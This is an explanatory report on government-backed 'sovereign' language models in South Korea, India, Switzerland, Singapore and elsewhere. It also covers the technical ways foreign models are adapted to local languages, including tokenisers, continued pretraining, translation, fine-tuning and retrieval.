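Many governments want more than a backup, which they could get by storing any good open-weight model on their own computers. They have paid for or endorsed models that they present as their country's own, but they disagree about what makes a model national. South Korea insists that domestic engineers train the weights themselves, while Singapore adapts American and Chinese models. Pakistan has announced a model without disclosing its size or how it is being built.

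### A three-part definition

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, looked for an accepted definition of a "sovereign LLM" (large language model) and found none. They then read policy reports, industry memos and interviews to see how people used the term. Their working definition covers models that meet three conditions:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, usually in line with national AI policy or with public money.
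2. The training data come from local sources, or the developers choose them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. Someone presents the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

The definition does not require a country to train its model from scratch. Chae and colleagues include Typhoon, from the Thai financial group SCBX, and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, although both are adapted versions of Llama 3, made by the American company Meta. They also include Mistral's models from France and Alibaba's Qwen2 from China. Developers in other countries often adapt Qwen models, so a national model can also be the foreign base for models built elsewhere.

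A model can meet one condition for being national and fail another. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 40B from scratch in 2023, and the Emirates promoted it as a national achievement. But its training data was mainly web pages in English and other European languages, and it did not support Arabic. The institute released an Arabic version two years later. Conversely, the Saudi company Humain presents a model that serves Arabic speakers, but MiniMax, a Chinese company, built it for Humain.

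The third condition is the weakest because it depends on how people describe a model. A model could meet it if a press release called it "sovereign", even if its weights stayed the same.

### South Korea's competition

The South Korean government set a much stricter standard. In June 2025 it launched a competition for a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The model had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The science ministry's guidance limited eligibility to domestic models whose developers did everything from design to pretraining. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, a fine-tuned foreign model would not qualify, regardless of its performance.

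In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia, led by SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI, the start-up Upstage and the cloud business of the internet company Naver. The Korea Times (2025) reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* that they were to share 200 billion won (roughly $145 million) in support. The support included chips, about 10 billion won of jointly purchased data from bodies such as the National Archives, and 20 billion won of broadcast video. In return, the teams proposed to let other companies use their models commercially. The stated aim was to use "purely domestic technology", though the chips came from Nvidia, and Naver's consortium included an American start-up.

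The ministry planned to test the models about every six months and drop teams until two remained. In the first round, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) counted for 40 points out of 100, ratings by a panel of ten experts for 35, and ratings by 49 experienced users for 25. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Only NC AI would have been eliminated based on scores alone, but the ministry also disqualified Naver on 15 January 2026.

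### What counts as "from scratch"?

Naver's model could process video and sound as well as text. Its encoders turned pictures and recordings into lists of numbers that the language model could use. Naver took the weights of these encoders from open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, and did not change them during its own training.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the result, did not object to teams using outside encoders, which he said developers often do. But in a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he said a team had to reset the weights and train them itself instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry did not consider this reply because the evaluation had already ended.

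Other teams faced accusations too. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another AI start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared some of the LayerNorm weights in the two models, which rescale the numbers passing through a network, and found them 96.8% similar. The next day Upstage held a public session and disclosed its full training record, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

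The 96.8% figure is less damning than it sounds. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size, and cosine similarity, the usual measure, is high for any two lists of such numbers. If the numbers in two unrelated lists have the same average *m* and vary independently around it with standard deviation *s*, the lists' similarity will be about *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²), which is 0.97 when *s* is 18% of *m*. Training logs are much better evidence because they record how the weights developed from their random starting values.

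Upstage stayed in the competition. Evaluators criticised it and SK Telecom for not properly crediting open-source work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical failing that did not disqualify them. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that officials then considered giving partial credit based on how much of a model's training was original, which would have made the rule less absolute.

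Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued that the ministry was testing the wrong thing. Lee told Digital Today that a country's developers need not have built a model from scratch if the country has the right and the ability to modify and run it independently.

The answer depends on the rule's purpose. The Asia Business Daily reports that the government feared an American or Chinese company might suddenly raise its fees or revoke a licence. The rule is stricter than this danger requires, since Naver's encoders had no restrictive licence and copies already on its computers would keep working. Naver could also train a replacement, though it would probably have to retrain part of the language model to read the new encoder's output. But borrowing a finished part defeats the purpose if the aim is for Korean engineers to learn to train every part of a modern model.

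Naver has since moved further from the ministry's definition. It says it will base its HyperCLOVA X models on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open Nvidia model, and add its own data and training methods. Chae and colleagues had called HyperCLOVA X one of the clearer examples of a sovereign LLM, and the new version could still meet their three conditions. The ministry has also been flexible elsewhere, choosing a Naver-led group in September 2026 to build a "sovereign" model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

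### The best benchmark score loses

Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the vacant place and received the same support as the others, including the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 chips. In August its model Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That score ranked it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*), but the ministry eliminated it.

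Motif objected and asked to see the detailed marks, which the ministry published on 27 August. The table combines the index scores from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) with the totals from *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026).

| Team | Model | Index score | Total out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
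| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

The index counted for only 25 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth about 4 points. Expert and user ratings outweighed this advantage. The ministry said that Motif was weaker on usability and practical application, and that all four teams had accepted the criteria in advance. It also asked Artificial Analysis whether the teams had tuned their models to the test. The company found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to Ahn (2026), in *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams*, a Korean report of the ministry's briefing.

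A government that wants people to use its model has good reason to reward usability. But the project had promised 95% of the world's best performance, and it eliminated the team that came closest to that level on its main international measure. The ministry used one ranking to pursue both goals, so the choice of weights determined which one took priority.

### A second Korean project

By then the ministry doubted that the competition could reach its performance target. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said in July that Korean developers received the equivalent of 500 to 735 chips, while a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). The remaining teams each got about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of 2026, worth about 40 billion won ($30 million)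 in rent. According to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026), officials were sceptical about spreading chips over several companies.

In October the government announced a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, and that the companies must match the state's investment. The project's stated aim is to compete with leading Chinese open-source models.

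The original competition continues, with two finalists due in February 2027, a month before the frontier project begins. Bae says industry needs cheaper, specialised models as well as frontier ones. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists and questions whether the older project would still be needed. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, dismissed the ministry's explanation that AI had changed faster than expected. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already improving when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

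Evidence of use is patchy. The city of Paju uses an LG model to handle residents' complaints, according to Digital Today. SK Telecom planned to offer A.X K1, its first model in the competition, through a service with over 10 million subscribers, though it is unclear how many of them would use it. Solar Open 2 had about 13,000 downloads by August. The largest test will be "AI for All", a public service built partly on domestic models. Edaily reports that it is aimed mainly at the roughly 21 million Koreans who use generative AI without paying for it. If they stay with foreign chatbots, Korea will have built models without showing that its citizens want to use them.

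### India's several teams

India also wants domestic models, but it supports teams with different approaches instead of holding a knockout competition. Singh and Sengupta note that the IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion). The mission covers chips, data and training as well as models.

The government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, as its first model builder in April 2025. Sarvam received the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, with a subsidy of about 99 crore rupees ($11 million). A month later it released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion parameters adapted from one by the French company Mistral. Critics mocked Sarvam for offering a modified French model and pointed to the small number of early downloads, though Sarvam-M was not the model the government had commissioned. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch,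 the larger with 105 billion parameters.

BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is more like a public institution. It emphasises *Bhartiya*, or Indian, data. The IndiaAI Mission awarded it 988.6 crore rupees ($113 million), ten times Sarvam's subsidy, for a longer programme. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters and covers the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Both BharatGen and Sarvam, a private company, can therefore claim to be building India's national model.

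On 26 November 2026, the Indian government launched Chariot-1, developed by Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams selected by the IndiaAI Mission. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Chariot-1 includes a language model and a speech model, both trained from scratch in India. The speech model covers English and ten Indian languages.

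Its most interesting feature is a shared alphabet. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil use different characters for the sound "ka", so an ordinary tokeniser treats them as unrelated. Chariot's method, IndicShift, represents 1,012 characters from 12 scripts with 350 letters, which helps the model apply what it learns in one language to another. Chariot reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokeniser, and a 5–8% improvement in Indian languages for the same computing power. IndicShift is open source, so other developers can test these figures and use the method. But the launch announcement did not give a parameter count, a cost or usage figures.

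Singh and Sengupta warn that India could build "sovereign inputs" without "sovereign outcomes", because it lacks a coordinated way to manage updates and correct bias after release. Having several competing models will make coordination harder, since each agency that adopts one will have to maintain it or rely on its developer.

### Switzerland's public model

The public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens.

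The Apertus team published the model's weights, code and intermediate versions and, unusually, the means to reconstruct its training data. Researchers at a university in another country who would not choose Apertus as a chatbot could still trace a strange answer back to the training text, or repeat part of the training with a different mix of languages.

The team also tried to respect the wishes of people who own the text. Websites can publish a file telling automated collectors to stay away, and the team applied these refusals retrospectively, removing pages that others had collected before a site objected. To make the model less likely to repeat text word for word, the team left some tokens out of the error calculation during training. The model still processes these tokens but is not trained to predict them, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a whole passage. Both measures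 limit what the model can learn from, and a developer that ignores such refusals has more training data.

Apertus fits the first part of Chae and colleagues' definition better than most commercial models do, but it fits the second part only loosely. About 40% of its data is in languages other than English, and it covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. Only a small part of this text comes from Switzerland. Switzerland's contribution is mostly the institutions, the computing centre and the rules for using data.

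Training Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on the public Alps supercomputer. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, offers the model to business customers, but it was intended mainly for researchers and developers from the start.

### Singapore keeps changing its base model

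Singapore's model, SEA-LION, covers about a dozen Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese and Tamil. Most of these languages have far more speakers outside Singapore than in it. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the model with public money. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million for a national programme of language models that included SEA-LION.

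AI Singapore trained the first version, released that year with up to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens. Southeast Asian languages made up about 13% of the text, much more than in American models at the time. But foreign open-weight models were improving quickly, and the next version, in 2024, started from Llama 3. Version 3 used Google's Gemma 2 and a newer Llama, and version 4, in 2025, used Gemma 3. In November 2025 AI Singapore added a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3.

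The Korean rule would have disqualified AI Singapore from version 2 onwards. But using other developers' base models lets it choose a better one every year and spend its own effort on regional text, translation and tests. It can also switch between American and Chinese suppliers if it loses one, though it could not easily replace both if they stopped publishing their best weights.

The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built Sahabat-AI, a model for Indonesian and local languages such as Javanese, partly on the third version of Singapore's SEA-LION. Indonesia's national model therefore draws on Singaporean work that itself started from an American model, and no single developer controls all of it.

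### Other projects compared

The table lists one model or model family from each of several projects. Its figures come mainly from the developers and governments concerned, and the uses listed may be incomplete.

| Model and country | Funder and developer | Origin and size | Languages | Openness | Stated purpose | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A.X K2, South Korea | State support; SK Telecom's group | From scratch; 688 billion parameters | Korean and others | Terms allow commercial use | World-class domestic model | SK Telecom planned to offer its predecessor to the public |
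| Sarvam-105B, India | State-subsidised chips; Sarvam AI | From scratch; 105 billion | English and 22 Indian languages | Open weights | Sovereign model for Indian languages | Sarvam's own chatbot |
| Chariot-1, India | IndiaAI Mission; Chariot AI | From scratch; size not given | English and Indian languages | Tokeniser method is open source | Language and speech technology for India | None reported at launch |
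| Apertus, Switzerland | Public universities and supercomputing centre | From scratch; 8 and 70 billion | Over 1,000 | Weights, code and data methods | Transparent public infrastructure | Swisscom's business platform |
| SEA-LION v4, Singapore | State; AI Singapore | Adapted from Gemma 3 or Qwen3; 27 or 32 billion in the main versions | About a dozen in the region | Open weights | Better AI for Southeast Asia | Indonesian developers built on version 3 |
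| Amália, Portugal | €5.5 million, mainly EU recovery funds; universities | Adapted from EuroLLM, a European model; 9 billion | European Portuguese | Open source | A model that doesn't default to Brazilian usage | Public services planned |
| Jais, UAE | The Emirati group G42 and partners | First version from scratch, 13 billion; a later one adapted from Llama 2 | Arabic and English | Open weights | Strong Arabic model | Public chatbot |
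| ALLaM, Saudi Arabia | State data authority, later with Humain | From scratch and Llama 2 versions; 7 to 70 billion | Arabic and English | A 7-billion version is open | Arabic and Islamic culture | Humain's chatbot |
| Latam-GPT, Chile and partners | About $550,000, mainly from a regional development bank; research centre CENIA | Adapted from Llama 3.1; 70 billion | Spanish and Portuguese | Open weights | Represent Latin America | Companies planned products at launch |
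| PLaMo-100B, Japan | State computing support; Preferred Networks | From scratch; 100 billion | Japanese and English | Weights for non-commercial use | Build domestic capability | Government staff use a related translation model |
| Buraq, Pakistan | Government | Not stated | Urdu and regional languages | Not stated | Keep Pakistani data in Pakistan | None; still being built |

The adapted models are usually cheaper, but some were also much less ambitious, so the costs are not a fair measure of efficiency. South Korea spends more than fifty times as much on chips for one team in six months as Chile's research centre spent on the first version of Latam-GPT. That version is a modified Llama, however, and even repeating the work fifty times would teach the centre little about designing a large model.

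Portugal took a middle course, building Amália on an existing European model. Jungco (2026), in *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, connects the July 2026 launch to Europe's wider push for sovereign infrastructure. Most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, so a model that writes fluent Portuguese may still sound foreign to people in Portugal.

Japan supports many developers. Its industry ministry, METI, has run the GENIAC programme since February 2024 to pay for computing power and bring developers together. The ministry selected 16 projects for the programme's fourth cycle, but no model in the programme is officially Japan's national model.

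Pakistan has supplied the fewest details. In October 2026 its IT minister said the country was building Buraq and acquiring computers to run it, according to The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026). Separately, the ministry says in its 2024–25 yearbook that it has developed a language model. Faisal (2026), in *Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model*, points out that the yearbook entry omits the model's name, size, languages, training data and purpose, and any explanation of whether it is connected to Buraq. Nobody outside the project can tell whether this model meets the first two parts of the definition, but it meets the third because the government has presented it as national.

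### Do the projects build skills or waste money?

The best argument for national models is that building them gives a country experienced engineers. Engineers who have trained a large model know how to clean trillions of tokens, keep thousands of chips working together and recover a failed run. They can use these skills on later models, and a foreign supplier will find it harder to mislead a ministry that employs some of them.

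South Korea offers some evidence of this. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, was set to list eight Korean models as notable, up from five, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Five of the eight came from the state competition, including models from both teams eliminated in the first round. ZDNet Korea's *After Dokpamo* (2026) reports that former contestants are applying what they learned in defence, shipbuilding and robotics. But Naver and LG were building large models before the competition began, so some of this would have happened anyway.

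Knowing how to train models also protects a country if foreign governments stop supporting open ones. Bae says that the United States has moved from promoting open models towards closed ones, and that China may do the same. Existing open weights would still work, but countries that only know how to adapt them would have no newer ones to adapt. A country that can train its own would fall behind more slowly. This is a good reason to keep an experienced team employed, though it doesn't require five teams or a model that matches the world's best.

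The case against these projects is strongest when they promise to catch up with the best models. Suppose the best model scores 50 on a test when a project begins, and the top score rises 10 points a year. A team that takes eighteen months to reach 95% of the original top score will score 47.5. The best model will then score 65, so the team will be at only 73% of the current top score. Ryu acknowledged this problem in January, when some Korean teams had exceeded the models they had chosen as targets but still trailed the best models.

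Duplication is a separate problem. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the Korean government to consider upgrading its existing models and to avoid paying twice for the same datasets. Some overlap is useful, because Motif would never have had its chance if the ministry had backed only one team in 2025. It is harder to justify several teams cleaning the same public archive in secret, or a new project starting without the old one's data and experience. An industry official quoted by Nam raised this last concern and asked the government to link the frontier project to the work companies had already done.

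Naver's decision to build on Nvidia's Nemotron also counts against training from scratch. Naver has the skills, data and chips to train its own models, but still judged a foreign base to be a better starting point. Its experience may have helped it adapt Nemotron well, but most smaller countries would reach the same conclusion sooner and at much lower cost.

A state can reduce the waste by paying first for resources that outlast any one model, such as licensed archives, recordings of spoken dialects, test sets and shared computers. The Swiss project is the best example, because its methods and code remain useful after its model falls behind. South Korea's jointly purchased data could serve the same purpose if companies outside the competition can use them. A government that wants engineers to practise training from scratch can then have them use smaller models, where a failed run costs thousands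 of dollars instead of millions.

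## How is a model adapted to a language and culture, and what foreign dependence remains?

Developers can fit a model to a language and culture in four ways. They can train one from scratch, or they can take a foreign model and continue its pretraining on local text, fine-tune it on local examples and preferences, or leave it unchanged and supply local documents and instructions with each question. Many national projects combine several of these methods. Methods that involve less training keep more of the foreign model, but even when a model is trained from scratch, its training data usually includes foreign text and sometimes the output of foreign models.

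### What each kind of training costs

A simple rule gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer needs about two operations for each of the model's parameters, or weights, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the weight. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this rule to compare models. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the rule counts only those.

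Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Continuing its pretraining on another 100 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>, 150 times less. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with three passes, takes 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, a million times less than training from scratch.

Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training from scratch would take 500,000 chip-hours and cost $1 million. Continued pretraining would cost about $6,700, and fine-tuning about $1. The main expense in fine-tuning is people's time, since writing 10,000 examples at ten minutes each takes nearly 1,700 hours.

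The computation needed to train a model from scratch varies widely. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on Switzerland's public model, estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training a much smaller Italian model, which its developers call sovereign, took less than a hundredth as many operations and about €500,000 of chip time.

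The final training run can be a small part of the cost of adapting a model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted a 397-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba's Qwen family for legal, tax and news work. The final run cost under $450,000, but the paper puts the total development cost at about $40 million, including staff, outside experts and experiments. Much of that went into research and software the company can reuse.

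### Most languages have too little text

Few languages have close to 15 trillion tokens of text online. Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, got 3.3 billion tokens from fifteen years of Armenian news articles after removing duplicates. A model would have to go through that collection about 4,500 times to train on 15 trillion tokens. In their tests on small models, repeating the data kept helping up to eight passes, but each doubling of the number of passes helped less than the one before.

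The available text also covers subjects unevenly. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the developers' Korean text came from the humanities and social sciences, while applied sciences made up only 0.1% of the tokens. A model trained only on such text would be better prepared to answer questions about history than about engineering.

Developers fill these gaps with English text and with synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Upstage trained Solar Open from scratch for South Korea's national competition. About 4.5 trillion of its 19.7 trillion training tokens were synthetic, and the share reached 64% in later phases, according to the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Upstage generated this text using only open models, partly to comply with licences. *KORMo* (2025) describes another Korean project that wanted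 only openly licensed data, but found so little that it generated Korean text from English source documents.

A model trained from scratch can therefore still pick up another model's assumptions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained on another's output may show a caricature of the first model's social biases. It adds that datasets of such output are usually too large to check fully, so a compromised source could hide harmful examples in them. Experts interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) worried that generated text often falls back on dominant, usually Western, values. These warnings concern synthetic data in general, so it is uncertain how strongly a foreign model shapes a national one this way.

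### Why some languages need more tokens

Researchers measure a tokeniser's efficiency by the average number of tokens it uses per word. A model that can read 8,000 tokens at once can read about 6,150 words at 1.3 tokens per word, which is close to the figure for English. In a language that averages 4 tokens per word, it can read only 2,000 words. Companies usually charge by the token, and models write one token at a time, so an answer with the same number of words would cost about three times as much in the second language and take about three times as long to write.

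The gap can be much larger in practice. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) studied 20 African languages and found that GPT-5's tokeniser uses 1.22 tokens a word for English, 2.26 for Yoruba and 8.97 for Amharic, which has its own script. So 8,000 tokens hold about 6,560 words of English, 3,540 of Yoruba and 890 of Amharic. Somide estimates that a chatbot handling a million queries a month would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic.

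That estimate probably overstates the difference, because it assumes the same number of words in both languages, and Amharic often needs fewer. For example, the single word *alhedkum* means "I did not go". Even so, the difference is large enough to determine whether a service is affordable.

The choice of base model greatly affects how many tokens a language needs. Amharic uses 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokeniser, but only 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4. Ovcharov (2026) found in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* that Greek takes 2.29 tokens per word with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 with Alibaba's Qwen3. Arakelyan and colleagues chose Gemma 4 partly because it uses about 4 tokens per Armenian word, while Llama 3.1 uses about 12.

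Developers who train a model from scratch can design its tokeniser themselves. Upstage included plenty of Korean text when it built the tokeniser for Solar Open. In ordinary Korean answers, each token covers 36% more text than with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so the same answer takes about a quarter fewer tokens.

### Extending the tokeniser and continuing pretraining

Developers who start from someone else's model can add tokens to it. The Indian company Gnani.AI did this with an open Nvidia model, as Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They worked in four steps:

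1. They kept the 131,072 existing tokens and added 32,000 more, built by joining pieces that often occur together in text from eight Indian languages. The average fell from 3.5 to 2.2 tokens a word, and Malayalam fell from 5.0 to 2.8.
2. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. They gave each new token the average of the lists for the old pieces that used to spell it.
3. They trained only these new numbers, on about 3 billion tokens. With Indian text alone, the model scored 50% on an English common-sense test that the original had passed at 79%. When they made a tenth of the text English, the score returned to 79%.
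4. They then trained the whole model on 1.27 trillion tokens of mixed English and Indian text.

At the reported speeds, the last step needs about 34,000 chip-hours, or five and a half days on the 256 chips used. Even at $3 per chip-hour, that would cost only about $100,000, partly because the model uses about a tenth of its weights for each token.

By the end of this training, the average score on a group of tests in Indian languages rose from 41.1% to 46.8%, while an English average fell from 70.6% to 68.0%. The new tokeniser helps much less when people type Indian languages in Latin letters. Tamil takes 2.3 tokens a word in its own script but 6.0 in Latin letters.

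Adding tokens can make a model worse if there is little text to learn them from. Arakelyan and colleagues tested this on a small Gemma 4 model, using 2 billion tokens of training. With the original tokeniser, the model became about 14% better at predicting Armenian text, but with 8,000 added Armenian tokens it became 40% worse than it was before training. Like Gnani.AI, they started each new token from an average, so Gnani.AI's better result is probably due to having over 600 times as much text and training the new tokens separately first. Developers working in a small language may therefore have to keep a foreign company's tokeniser and pay the higher running costs that come with it.

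### What a model forgets

Further training can damage a model's existing abilities, because the same weights hold both the old abilities and the new ones. Arakelyan and colleagues continued Gemma 4's pretraining on a mixture of three-quarters Armenian news, with some English and computer code. The model's Armenian grammar improved slightly, but its score on an Armenian reading-comprehension test fell from 62% to 41%.

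Changing the weights more gently brought the score back to 55%. Replacing some of the news, equal to 6% of the whole mixture, with maths and science problems in Armenian and English then raised it to 72%, well above the original model's score. An earlier Armenian model, HyGPT, writes more grammatically than the Google model it came from but scores 17 points lower on the same comprehension test. Its developers have not published their method, so the cause is uncertain, but both cases show that a national model can become more fluent while losing knowledge.

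English training text is useful even when the only aim is to improve a model in another language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 further on Basque, once with Basque alone and once with 20% English. The two versions predicted Basque text about equally well, but the one trained with English scored 34% on Basque exams and similar questions, compared with 29% for the Basque-only version and 27% for the original model.

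The Basque-only version became worse at working out a task from examples. In one test, the model is given several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and must then give the largest number in a new list. The original model scored 45% on a set of such puzzles. It kept nearly all of this ability when the training included English, but its score fell to 20% when the training did not. Most of the loss happened very early, and including English in only the first tenth of the training was almost as good as including it throughout.

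The effect was much smaller in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model, where the version trained with English led by less than one point on the Basque questions. Including English also doesn't preserve every ability, since the Armenian model lost much of its reading comprehension even though a fifth of its training text was English. Developers need to include text that exercises the abilities they want the model to keep.

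This is a problem for anyone adapting an open-weight model, because its original training text is seldom public. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) offers a workaround in which the model generates text resembling its original training data and is then trained on it, though most of the experiments used tiny models. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) instead kept selected layers of a Gemma 3 model fixed while training the rest on new languages. This protected reading comprehension but had mixed effects on translation.

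### What translated text brings with it

Machine translation can produce far more text than many languages have. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web pages into 36 languages. The Maltese translation has 182 times as much text as the largest comparable collection of original Maltese pages.

They then trained some small models on translated text and others on original text. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to reach the score that the others reached after 100 billion. But on tests of Norwegian idioms and local knowledge, models trained on original Norwegian text did better.

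The main result overstates the benefit of translation for two reasons. The English pages were unusually good, so the comparison is partly between better and worse writing. Many standard tests are also translated from English, and Idahl and colleagues found that the test questions tended to resemble the translated pages more closely than pages originally written in the target language. A country that used these tests to judge its training data could end up favoring text about other countries.

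A translated text keeps its original subject, so a house-buying guide translated into Maltese might still explain American mortgages. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) found that a small Hindi model trained on translated stories scored 6.39 for its writing, against 8.16 for one trained on synthetic stories. The likely reasons included foreign names, other traces of the source culture, and unnatural grammar.

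Maths carries fewer assumptions of this kind, and its translations are easier to check. For the Armenian model, Google's Gemini translated the problems and an OpenAI model then tried to solve them in Armenian. When the OpenAI model got a problem wrong, the developers gave it the English original. If it failed on that too, they kept the problem but labelled it. If it solved the English version, they had the problem translated again, and dropped the problem if later attempts also failed. Two native speakers later judged 299 of 300 sampled problems valid.

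About 85% of the full collection consists of science problems generated by Qwen models and taken from Nvidia datasets. The best open Armenian model was therefore built with technology from at least three American companies and one Chinese company, not counting the chips. This is a milder dependence than renting a model, because the developers have the finished problems on their own computers and nobody can cut off their access. But if Armenia lost access to the foreign models, it would need another translator to produce more problems.

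### Fine-tuning on local instructions and preferences

A model may know a custom and still handle it badly. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research review, concludes that more local data is necessary but does not guarantee that a model will reason appropriately about local culture. Fine-tuning addresses this problem more directly.

Local people can write the example answers used to train a model, or choose the better of two answers, such as two letters of condolence. This can change the manners and opinions in the model's answers with relatively little data, but it is a poor way to teach the model a language it can barely process.

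Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London used training of this kind, based on written principles from a project open to public contributions, to change how a Qwen model handles politics. On their test of political neutrality, the original model scored 51.5, a version with only its values retrained scored 85.3, and the finished Thomson model scored 97.3. A developer can therefore change much of a foreign model's political output. But the test covers only the questions its designers thought to ask, so assumptions about families or medicine could remain undetected.

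Later training can also undo earlier work on language. Gnani.AI finished its model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each task and a program rewards the better ones. The tasks included maths problems and office work, and the rewards did not depend on the language of the answer. The model's maths improved greatly, but on a test that asks for answers from passages in Indian languages, the share of answers it gave in English rose from 9% to 92%.

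English answers had earned slightly higher rewards on average, and nothing penalised switching to English. Raj and colleagues also built an experimental version with a reward for using the requested language, among other changes. On the same test, the score was 36.5 before reinforcement learning, 17.2 in the released model and 50.4 in the experimental version, which the company has not released. The company therefore released a model it calls "Indic-first" that answered some Indian-language questions in English. A small group of native speakers trying it before release would have noticed this quickly.

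### Leaving the model unchanged

The last method needs no training, so the model's weights stay the same. When someone asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a local collection and gives them to the model along with the question. The operator can also give the model standing instructions to answer in Slovenian, follow Slovenian law and use the formal form of address.

Processing the extra text takes little computing. When answering, a model performs only about two operations per weight for each token, so giving the 8-billion-parameter model 3,000 extra tokens takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. A ministry could answer 100 million questions this way before the extra text used as much computing as continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens.

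Documents that a system retrieves to answer a question are also much easier to correct than a trained model. If a tax rule changes, an official can replace the document the same day, whereas a trained model may go on repeating the old rule. An archive or a language community can withdraw a text from the collection, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from that text. If the model runs on a foreign company's servers, however, that company receives every retrieved passage along with the user's question.

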